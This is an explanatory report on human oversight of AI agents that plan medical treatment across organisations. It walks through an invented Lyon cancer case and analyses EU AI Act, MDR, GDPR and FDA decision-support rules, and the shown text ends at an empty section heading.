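# Human oversight of AI agents that plan medical treatment across organisations

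## What treatment-planning agents do and where a human can step in

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a patient record system. Agents that plan medical treatment gather a patient's results, draft a plan and prepare the orders to carry it out. Human oversight of these agents means that people can check their work, correct it and halt it when something goes wrong. Some agents also hand parts of a task to agents or people in other organisations. The agent that splits up the task is called the orchestrating agent, and a delegation chain is the series of parties through which the task and the authority to do it pass.

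Even within a single hospital, someone has to decide which of an agent's steps must wait for a person, and who that person should be. When the steps are spread across several organisations, and sometimes several countries, someone also has to work out who can see enough of them to judge.

### From reading the record to sending an order

Clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care, is much older than AI agents. Most of it works in a single step, taking in data and producing a warning, a risk score or a suggestion. A current example is Best Care Choices for My Patient, a tool from Epic, a leading American vendor of record systems. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes the tool as showing a clinician which treatments similar patients received and what worked for them. The clinician then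 chooses a treatment and takes any further steps.

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes agents by four functions: planning breaks a goal into steps, action carries out the steps through other software, reflection checks the results, and memory keeps the patient's context from one step to the next. For instance, an agent asked to improve a patient's blood-thinning treatment can look up the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and propose a monitoring schedule. *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) compares AI that only makes recommendations to a navigation system, which suggests routes, and an agent to a robotaxi, which drives the passenger there.

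The steps are easiest to follow in a test environment. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, inside a working record system. The agent receives an instruction with its role, the patient, the date and the documents it has to produce. It cannot see the whole record at once, so it queries parts such as laboratory results, medication and notes, and each answer shapes the next query. It uses these data to calculate scores, weigh diagnoses and select a treatment. It then orders a drug, with dose and frequency, or requests a scan or referral, and writes a note documenting the plan. A task took 27 tool calls on average.

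For oversight, the most important distinction is between reading a patient's record and writing to it, because only writing changes the record, for example by adding a prescription. A hospital can therefore let an agent search records without letting it write to them, or let it write drafts that take effect only after a clinician signs them.

The results give reason to keep that signature. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, but only 28% when it had to succeed in all three separate runs. An agent that handles a case correctly once may fail on the same case the next time, so an approver cannot rely on its past success. Liu and colleagues found failures in retrieval, reasoning and action, so someone who checks only the finished order may not notice that the agent never looked up a laboratory result. These figures date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

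Radiotherapy planning is iterative. A planner sets goals for the dose to the tumour and limits for the organs around it, planning software computes the resulting dose, and the planner checks how much radiation each organ would receive and adjusts the settings. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models did the planner's job. The models were given five example cases and a description of how physicists work, and then adjusted the settings round by round. Their plans fitted the dose to the target more closely and spread it more evenly than manual plans did. Both measures concern the quality of the plan for a given scan and can't show whether it was the right scan.

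### Approval, review and the power to stop

Prior approval, which much of the literature calls human-in-the-loop, means that a person reviews an action before it takes effect. The action has to wait for this person, the approver, to decide. After-the-fact review covers all or a sample of the actions that have already taken effect. The power to stop is less selective, because a person who halts the agent or closes its access to the record system stops its work for every patient.

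The kind of human oversight a hospital needs at a given step depends largely on whether staff can undo that step. They can move a wrongly booked appointment the next morning, so checking a sample of bookings each week may be enough, but they cannot reverse a chemotherapy infusion. A drug order or an approved radiation dose plan is a treatment action, meaning a step that changes a patient's care. Reviewing a treatment action afterwards often comes too late for the patient concerned and mainly helps later patients.

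Being able to stop an agent does not replace approving its orders. An oncologist who rejects one order leaves the agent running for everyone else, and an administrator must first know that something is wrong before shutting it down. A shutdown may also force patients halfway through treatment to wait while staff prepare orders by hand.

Approval protects the patient only if the approver has the information that the agent lacked. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a hypothetical sepsis algorithm that recommends fluids and an antibiotic for a patient whom this treatment would kill because of kidney failure. A clinician who doesn't know about the kidney failure has little reason to refuse. Agents can also influence a decision before anything comes up for approval. According to *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), agents that work in the record may do so even when they place no orders, which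 is a reason to measure how their drafts change clinicians' final decisions.

Researchers have proposed scales for how much an agent does alone. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, a clinician confirms every decision. In the middle, the agent divides up the task and calls its tools unprompted, and a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At the top, the agent runs a whole workflow and turns to a human only for exceptions. Such scales give the whole system a single grade, which hides differences between tasks. For example, a hospital's agent may search the record on its own but need a signature for every prescription. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* instead sorts uses by the harm an error could do, and places treatment planning in a tier where mistakes can reach the patient even when a clinician signs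 off. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing governance frameworks do not define how oversight should grow with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful.

### One patient, four actions

In this invented case, a hospital in Lyon treats a patient with lung cancer who has had one course of chemotherapy and now needs radiotherapy and another drug. The hospital uses an orchestrating agent from a company in Boston. The agent delegates dose planning to a radiotherapy centre in Utrecht. A laboratory in Boston interprets the tumour's sequencing, looking for genetic changes that suggest which drug is likely to work. The patient receives all treatment in Lyon.

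| Action | Who carries it out | Who could stop it beforehand | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | The orchestrating agent, through an account in the Lyon record system | The hospital's records administrator, by limiting or closing the account | An audit of the access log; the hospital cannot call back data that have left |
| Draft the plan | The orchestrating agent, with the laboratory's interpretation | The hospital, by not assigning the task; the laboratory, by withholding a doubtful interpretation | The oncologist in Lyon can reject or rewrite the draft |
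| Compute the dose | The centre in Utrecht | The centre's medical physicist, by declining the request or asking for better data | The physicist can hold the plan back, and the radiation oncologist in Lyon can refuse to approve it |
| Send the drug order | The orchestrating agent, once the oncologist has signed | The oncologist, by refusing to sign | The pharmacist can refuse to dispense, and a nurse can halt the infusion; the dose already given stays in the body |

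Reading and drafting are not treatment actions, and a person who had to approve each of the agent's roughly two dozen tool calls might as well do the work alone. The hospital therefore has to control what the agent reads mainly through permissions set in advance. The dose plan becomes a treatment action when the radiation oncologist approves it, and the drug order becomes one when the agent sends it. At both points, a named person in Lyon can still say no before the patient is affected.

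The company in Boston can switch its agent off at any stage, but it does not know the patient and has no clinical grounds for objecting to a particular order. The oncologist can judge the order clinically, but she can stop only what appears on her screen. Stopping the agent in one place also does not stop the work everywhere. If Lyon closes the agent's account after the request has gone to Utrecht, the centre there will go on computing until someone tells it to stop.

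In a second version of the case, the hospital is in Sacramento, California, and the other parties stay where they are. The practical powers in the table pass to the equivalent staff in Sacramento. The law that binds them changes, and so does the route of the data. The Lyon patient's data cross the Atlantic to reach Boston, while the Sacramento patient's data cross it to reach Utrecht.

### What gets lost between organisations

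Each party in the Lyon case sees only part of the process. The company has logs of its own agent's steps, the centre in Utrecht has a scan and a request for a dose plan, and the laboratory has sequencing data and a question. The oncologist has a finished proposal, but unless the system shows her, she may not know that the dose planning went to Utrecht, or whether a person or another agent wrote the laboratory's interpretation.

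Suppose the orchestrating agent sends Utrecht an old scan, taken before chemotherapy shrank the tumour. The planning software computes a good plan for the tumour as it was. The physicist checks the plan against that old scan, finds a match, and releases it. The plan arrives in Lyon with every dose limit met, so it passes every check even though it would irradiate healthy lung tissue.

Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, warn of errors like this, which compound across dependent steps before a person intervenes. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, cite work by Bedi and colleagues on agents that rarely invented facts when they worked alone. When the same agents were joined into a pipeline, they did so at rates approaching 14%, because earlier mistakes led later agents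 to fabricate.

The interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues include a more ordinary example. To order a wheelchair for a patient, nurses, doctors and administrators have to pass forms to one another, check the insurance and find out what equipment is available. An agent that fills in the form leaves much of that coordination undone. Responsibility, like the work, is spread across several people and organisations. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe developers who call their systems mere tools, hospitals that point to the vendor's promises, and clinicians who carry the liability whether or not they follow the advice. Health professionals interviewed for a separate study, *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, described a similar imbalance, in which the agent takes over tasks but clinicians still have a duty to monitor them and deal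 with the consequences.

Chains across companies are also becoming easier to build. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Epic launched a feature that lets its agents read information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. There are proposals for keeping authority limited along a chain, such as Google DeepMind's delegation framework, but they help the oncologist in Lyon only if the other parties adopt them too.

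### How much autonomy hospitals allow

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* also describes in detail what hospitals let agents do. Between August and December 2025, the researchers held video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 20 people in the United States: developers, people who fit AI systems into hospital work, and clinicians and other users. They selected some participants for their roles and reached others through referrals. They analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, which develops categories from the material instead of starting from a hypothesis, and stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no substantially new categories.

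Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight. One researcher called them "0% autonomous", and another participant knew of none that makes a clinical judgment by itself. One system described in the interviews comes close to treatment planning. It helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses to the brain. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues see a contradiction between what vendors advertise as "agentic" and the closely supervised assistants that hospitals use.

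They conclude that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings, but 20 interviews cannot establish this. Most participants worked at academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions. The sample included few patients, administrators, regulators or frontline clinicians with little exposure to AI. The team also relied on what participants reported and did not observe their work.

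*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) identified 8,532 AI-related trials registered up to April 2026. Language models did most of the sorting, so the counts are approximate. Treatment recommendation accounted for 9% of all the trials. Only 184 trials involved systems that can change treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Of these 184, 68% concerned glucose control, where a device can soon measure the effect of its last adjustment. One trial lets an algorithm dose an anaesthetic with no anaesthesiologist involved in the decision. The effects of a cancer plan can't be measured as quickly, so success with glucose control is little evidence of how well such systems would plan cancer treatment.

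Hospital executives described a similar situation in early 2026. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents — just not on the clinical side*, Mass General Brigham's chief information officer said the health system had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and an executive at Northwestern Medicine placed high-stakes clinical uses in "the first inning". Intermountain Health, by contrast, used an agent to sort more than 150,000 computer support requests in five months.

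In February 2026, Oracle Health extended its agent to create orders for tests, imaging, prescriptions and referrals during a visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CIOs weigh opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI*. The same week, Epic released a tool that listens to the visit, drafts the note and suggests orders. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reported that at least seven organisations were already using it.

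By July, Advocate Health was running what Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* calls "autonomous agents" in its inpatient pharmacies. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes a more modest role, in which the agent summarises a patient's history, medication and notes to help a pharmacist verify the order. The pharmacist still decides, but the summary is now part of the check meant to catch wrong orders, and a pharmacist who relies on it may miss whatever it leaves out. ECU Health, which uses agents to summarise records for transfers and discharge, reports saving about 20 hours of chart review each week, with no hallucinations. The hallucination count is the hospital's own and does not include omissions.

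There is little independent evidence on such products. Of the 29 agents in Xu and colleagues' table, 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and none had reached the tier that requires a prospective test of clinical impact. Vendors are planning uses that this evidence does not yet support. In *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, Diaz (2026) reported in October that the company is exploring agents for these visits. Utah has pilots in which an AI system renews certain prescriptions with less prior approval.

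## Finding the oversight duties under EU law

In the Lyon case, the oncologist can refuse a drug order because the hospital's workflow allows it. Whether EU law requires the hospital to allow this depends on three regulations. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets safety requirements for medical products, including software. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement.

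A hospital has to start with the MDR, because whether medical software is high-risk under the AI Act depends largely on how the MDR classifies it.

### From medical device to high-risk AI system

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The manufacturer's advertising and instructions both count as evidence of that purpose, so a vendor that promotes an agent for treatment planning can't avoid the rules with a disclaimer. In *Snitem* (2017), a case about software that helped French hospital doctors prescribe, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though the software never acts on the body. The ruling concerned the directive that preceded the MDR, but an agent that drafts a chemotherapy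 order from a patient's results does at least as much as that software did.

Tools that only draft text are harder to classify under the medical device rules. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into draft record entries, are devices. Some assessments concluded that a scribe is not a device if a doctor reviews and confirms each draft. The article reports a push towards treating scribes as devices, some in classes that need outside assessment. A product that drafts the note and also suggests orders, as Epic's does, is harder to keep outside the device rules than one that only drafts.

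Rule 11 in the MDR's Annex VIII then determines the risk class of most software. According to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, software that supplies information for decisions on diagnosis or therapy is at least Class IIa today. It is Class IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The wrong cancer drug can kill, so the Boston company's agent belongs in Class III under the wording of the rule. The dose-planning software in Utrecht is at least Class IIb because a separate rule covers products that influence radiotherapy equipment. Software that interprets tumour sequencing falls under the IVDR, a parallel regulation for in vitro diagnostics.

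Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a decision could do, regardless of how much the software does alone. A tool that recommends a drug can therefore end up in the same class as an agent that also sends the order.

Manufacturers of Class I software declare conformity themselves. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the product. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, and the product needs this kind of third-party assessment. Annex I includes the MDR and the IVDR. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including clinical decision support, are therefore high-risk. A self-certified tool can still be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses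 such as emergency patient triage.

Two exceptions matter to hospitals. Under the 2026 amendments, a component that only adds convenience or efficiency is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. This exception would usually cover a module that books appointments, though perhaps not one that books chemotherapy cycles a patient cannot safely miss. The second exception is for hospitals that build their own agents. The MDR lets a health institution make devices for its own patients without a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. On a literal reading, Article 6(1) then does not apply, although the patient faces the same risk.

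### What the provider has to build in

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. Article 14, on human oversight, mainly requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can do this through product features, measures it specifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Autonomy plays no part in Rule 11, but under Article 14 an agent that sends orders needs stronger oversight than a tool that suggests them.

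Article 14 then lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong. For the agent in Lyon, these limits should include the inconsistency between runs that PhysicianBench found. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If this point stood alone, a warning in the manual could arguably satisfy it, but the general requirement of effective oversight suggests that more is needed. The Act sets no measure of effectiveness, such as the share of planted errors that an approver should catch.

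Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. The oncologist in Lyon can hardly do this if her screen does not show that the dose plan is based on an old scan. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, and the meaning is unclear for a delegation chain, because halting the agent in Lyon does not stop the work in Utrecht.

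Some provisions of the Act do apply to chains of agents. Oversight has to address risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include behaviour that results from interaction with other AI systems. The company in Boston therefore has to consider what happens when its agent deals with another organisation's agent. Under Article 13, it must also describe the oversight measures in its instructions and, when appropriate, specify the input data the system needs. It would be useful to specify a maximum age for scans.

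### What the hospital has to do

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The Act does not specify a profession or grade, or limit how many orders one person may review in an hour. Article 26(3) lets the hospital organise its staff and resources as it chooses when it carries out the measures in the provider's instructions.

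The hospital must also follow those instructions and monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The same article requires the hospital to keep logs and report serious incidents.

Under Article 26, a deployer must make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. The hospital in Lyon holds the scans, but its agent chose to send the old one. The text is unclear on whether a hospital controls a selection that its agent makes. The safer course is to assume that it does and have someone check the scan's date before the request leaves the hospital.

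The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them applies to uses in Annex III, but not to medical devices as such. The French Public Health Code partly fills this gap by requiring professionals who use a machine-learning device in a patient's care to make sure the patient knows.

### Whether each action needs prior approval

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act contains a general rule that a person must approve each action before it takes effect. Legislators did include such a rule for remote biometric identification systems in Article 14(5), under which a deployer generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no equivalent rule for prescriptions or radiation doses.

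Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the risk, and overseers must be able to override or reverse the output in any particular case. Staff can override an irreversible treatment action only before it happens, so the most convincing reading of the article is that such actions need prior approval. For steps that staff can undo, the article leaves room for review afterwards.

The instructions for use can also make prior approval compulsory. If the company in Boston specifies that an oncologist must sign each drug order, Article 26(1) requires the hospital to arrange this. A hospital that is considering relaxing approval should therefore check both the Act and the provider's instructions.

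Nobody has tested these readings in enforcement, because the articles do not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing notes that the harmonised standards, which would turn the general requirements into technical ones, are not yet in place. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission must issue guidelines to help operators of systems covered by Annex I comply.

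### Suppliers, and hospitals that become providers

Under Article 25(1), a hospital takes on the provider's duties, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the hospital's IT department connects a general office agent to the record system and instructs it to plan chemotherapy, the hospital has changed the agent's purpose. If the result is high-risk under Article 6, the hospital becomes its provider and has to meet the design requirements of Article 14 and obtain a conformity assessment, in addition to its duties as deployer.

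A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Removing the signature step from the Boston company's agent could qualify if the company had the agent assessed with that step in place.

The original provider normally has to help the new one. Under the amended Article 25(2), this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that no one should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that uses a system for medical purposes despite the vendor's ban may therefore take on all the duties of a provider without being entitled to the vendor's help.

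Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose models, tools or services it builds into the system. The agreement must secure the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The company in Boston would need such an agreement with the supplier of its language model. It would also need one with the centre in Utrecht if it sold dose planning as part of its own product.

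The hospital in Lyon is in a weaker position if it hires the centre directly, because both are then deployers, each responsible for its own software, and Article 25 gives neither a right to information from the other. The hospital would need a contract requiring the Utrecht centre to report which scan it used and who checked the plan.

### Which duties bind now

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. The date for devices had been 2 August 2027. Articles 14, 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules, so no party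 in the Lyon case has to comply with them before August 2028.

Cuatrecasas explains that a provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a type and model on the market before the deadline may keep selling that type afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends this exemption. Vendors often revise agents, and replacing the underlying language model could well be such a change, but the Act does not address this example. A hospital that buys an agent in early 2028 should therefore ask for the Article 14 features in the contract.

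The Commission may also reduce the requirements before they start to apply. Under the new Article 2(13), it must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These are detailed rules made under powers granted by the legislators, and they may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law gives equal or better protection. In its provisional text of May 2026, the Council of the European Union said the aim was to reduce duplication while keeping the same level of protection. The range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could use this power to relax what the company in Boston must build, but not to relieve the hospital of assigning overseers.

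The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, suited to the staff's training and to the people on whom the system is used. The original wording required a "sufficient level" of literacy, but under the amended text no one has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The MDR and the GDPR also apply now. In practice, oversight will depend mostly on the manufacturer's device file and the hospital's own rules until 2028.

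### The dispute over medical devices

During the negotiations on the Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Under Article 2(2), almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B. Human oversight requirements would apply to medical devices only once the Commission or the legislators had written them into the product law itself. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a statement on the March 2026 vote, says the aim was to prevent overlap with sectoral safety rules.

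The device industry supported the move. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026), who works for the industry's trade association, gives the example of pathology software for detecting cancer. Its manufacturer already has to demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety throughout the product's life, so a separate AI procedure would duplicate the work without adding a meaningful check. Olbrechts argues that the AI requirements would survive within the device rules, where notified bodies could assess them in their clinical context. He concedes that the transition could leave a period in which neither regime clearly applies, and that some notified bodies lack the necessary expertise.

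Three academics made the opposing case in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). They objected that hospitals already use medical AI, while the replacement safeguards would depend on future acts with no guaranteed date or scope. They also argued that device law deals poorly with biased training data and unequal results across patient groups. Most important for oversight, they argued that the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, so moving devices would remove the duties on hospitals and other organisations where clinicians use the AI.

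The industry's argument about duplication is persuasive for product assessment but less so for Article 26, because a notified body that examines an agent does not learn whether the hospital in Lyon gives its oncologist enough time to read the orders. Olbrechts would carry over the part of the Act that contains the deployer duties, but he would place the requirements in the MDR's Annex I, which is an awkward place for a duty on hospital management because it concerns the safety and performance of devices.

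The legislators kept medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the agreement of 7 May followed the Council's position, and that industrial AI was exempted after pressure from Germany but medical devices were not. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the device rules has reopened the question. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned in September 2026 that the proposal would move devices to Section B after all, so the human oversight requirements would no longer apply directly. The association represents testing organisations, so it has its own interest in how the EU regulates assessment. On 3 December, Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării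 și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing duplicate AI requirements and wants the Commission to write tailored rules through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which would answer part of the academics' objection. Parliament is due to vote in plenary during its 14 to 17 December session, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

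The reform would also rewrite Rule 11. AboutPharma describes a version that classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output matters in managing it. Software that informs care in non-serious situations would fall into Class I, so it would no longer need a notified body and would usually cease to be high-risk under Article 6(1). Arnold & Porter do not expect Parliament's draft to widen Class I significantly, and software for cancer treatment would stay in a higher class regardless. The hospital in Lyon should plan for Article 26 as it stands but watch the reform, because a move to Section B before August 2028 would mean that the article never applied to its agent.

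### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The GDPR addresses oversight through patients' rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes the right. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Paragraph 4 allows such decisions to be based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards in both cases.

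Choosing a cancer drug plainly has a significant effect on the patient, but it is harder to say whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. An oncologist who signs every order without reading it would not meet this standard. Article 22 of the GDPR thus already requires something close to what Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require from 2028.

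The *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 matters when one organisation's output largely determines another's decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a debt and sent this score to a lender, which refused the loan. SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it had not produced.

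The Lyon case is similar. If the laboratory's software alone interprets the sequencing and the oncologist nearly always prescribes the drug it indicates, the interpretation may be the decision that Article 22 covers. A signature in Lyon would then not be enough, and someone at the laboratory might have to review the interpretation before sending it out. Utrecht is in a better position because a medical physicist checks the dose plan there.

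The analogy is limited because the Court was ruling on credit scores and contracts, whereas an oncologist normally weighs a laboratory result against the patient's condition and wishes. SCHUFA also produced scores on its own account as a controller, the GDPR's term for the party that decides why and how to process the data. If the laboratory or the company in Boston acts purely on the hospital's instructions, the hospital remains the controller and is itself responsible for complying with Article 22. Hospitals can reduce the risk by recording how often clinicians depart from each supplier's output and why. If a clinician never departs from it, the hospital needs to find out whether the supplier is excellent or the clinician has stopped checking.

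The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would keep the stricter paragraph on health data, so it would change little for treatment. Parliament was still working on the rest of the package in March 2026, so a hospital should check the proposal's status before relying on the current wording of Article 22.

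### The duties in the Lyon case

The table assigns the duties on the assumption that the reform of the device rules does not change them first.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Oversight duties from 2 August 2028 | Duties that bind now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Boston | Provider of the orchestrating agent | Build in the Article 14 abilities; describe oversight measures in the instructions; make written agreements with suppliers | Meet the MDR's requirements; support staff's AI literacy |
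| Hospital in Lyon | Deployer of the agent | Assign competent, trained overseers with authority; follow the instructions; check the input data it controls; suspend use if a risk appears | Ensure meaningful human involvement under GDPR Article 22; support AI literacy |
| Centre in Utrecht | Deployer of its dose-planning software, if that is an AI system | The same deployer duties for that software | Support AI literacy; meet its own GDPR duties |
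| Laboratory in Boston | Deployer, if it interprets the sequencing with a high-risk AI system | The same deployer duties for that system | Support AI literacy; review the interpretation if *SCHUFA* applies to it |

The Act can apply to the two parties in Boston even though they are outside the EU. It covers providers anywhere that put systems on the EU market, and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. The company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a high-risk agent there. The makers of the software in Utrecht and at the laboratory have their own duties as providers.

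None of the duties in the table makes anyone responsible for the whole chain. The hospital comes closest, because it deploys the orchestrating agent and treats the patient. But Article 26 concerns the hospital's use of that agent and gives it no authority over the physicist in Utrecht, so the hospital has to obtain that authority by contract.

In the Sacramento version, the centre in Utrecht keeps its duties as a deployer, since the Act applies to deployers in the EU wherever the patient is. The hospital in California might also fall under the Act, if the request its agent sends to Utrecht counts as output used in the EU. The text permits this reading, although legislators probably did not have such a case in mind. Most of the hospital's oversight duties come from American law.

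## Finding the oversight duties under US federal law

Federal law has no direct counterpart to Article 14 or Article 26 of the EU AI Act. Its requirements for the agent in Sacramento depend mainly on whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence of safety and effectiveness before the company in Boston sells it. If it is not, the FDA does not review it, and the clinician who reads its output is the main safeguard.

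### Four conditions for staying outside device regulation

Congress drew the line in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's non-binding guidance on the amendment, lists four conditions. Decision support software is not a device if it meets all of them:

- The data condition: the software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
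- The information condition: its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- The recommendation condition: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The independent-review condition: it enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the intent is not for them to rely primarily on it when treating a patient.

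The conditions apply separately to each software function, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. If an agent lists drugs from a written diagnosis and also measures tumours on scans, at least the measuring function is a device.

### Why independent review works as an oversight rule

The independent-review condition lets vendors avoid device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of each recommendation their software makes. It does not require anyone to supervise the software. A vendor that cannot show the basis of its recommendations may still sell the product, but has to satisfy the FDA first.

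In the guidance, the FDA recommends that vendors state who should use the software, which patients it is for, and what data it needs, including the required quality. Vendors should also explain in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should show what is unknown about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. For the oncologist in Sacramento, it could show that the record contains no recent kidney function result, or that the only scan predates the chemotherapy.

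Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a tool is regulated as a device can depend on what it discloses to the clinician. A tool that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by their results in clinical studies can avoid regulation as a device if it provides the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings on the drug's label. A similar tool for ranking depression treatments is a device because it leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify which studies best match the patient.

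According to the transcript of an FDA public meeting in March 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations. This is hard for an agent because a language model can write a plausible rationale that does not reflect how it reached its output, and the rationale is unlikely to mention a laboratory result that the agent never looked up. The oncologist could check more if the agent linked to the results and guideline passages it used and listed what it searched for and did not find.

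The condition is also limited because it concerns the software's intended use rather than how clinicians actually use it. Software does not become a device because an oncologist signs every recommendation without reading it. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the Court of Justice asked how strongly the lender actually drew on the score. The FDA also does not specify which usability tests would show that clinicians can review a recommendation, although it may request such tests when it has doubts.

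The FDA takes automation bias into account. It distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The bias grows when a decision is urgent, since the clinician has less time to consider other information. The agency therefore does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review condition.

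### What changed in January 2026

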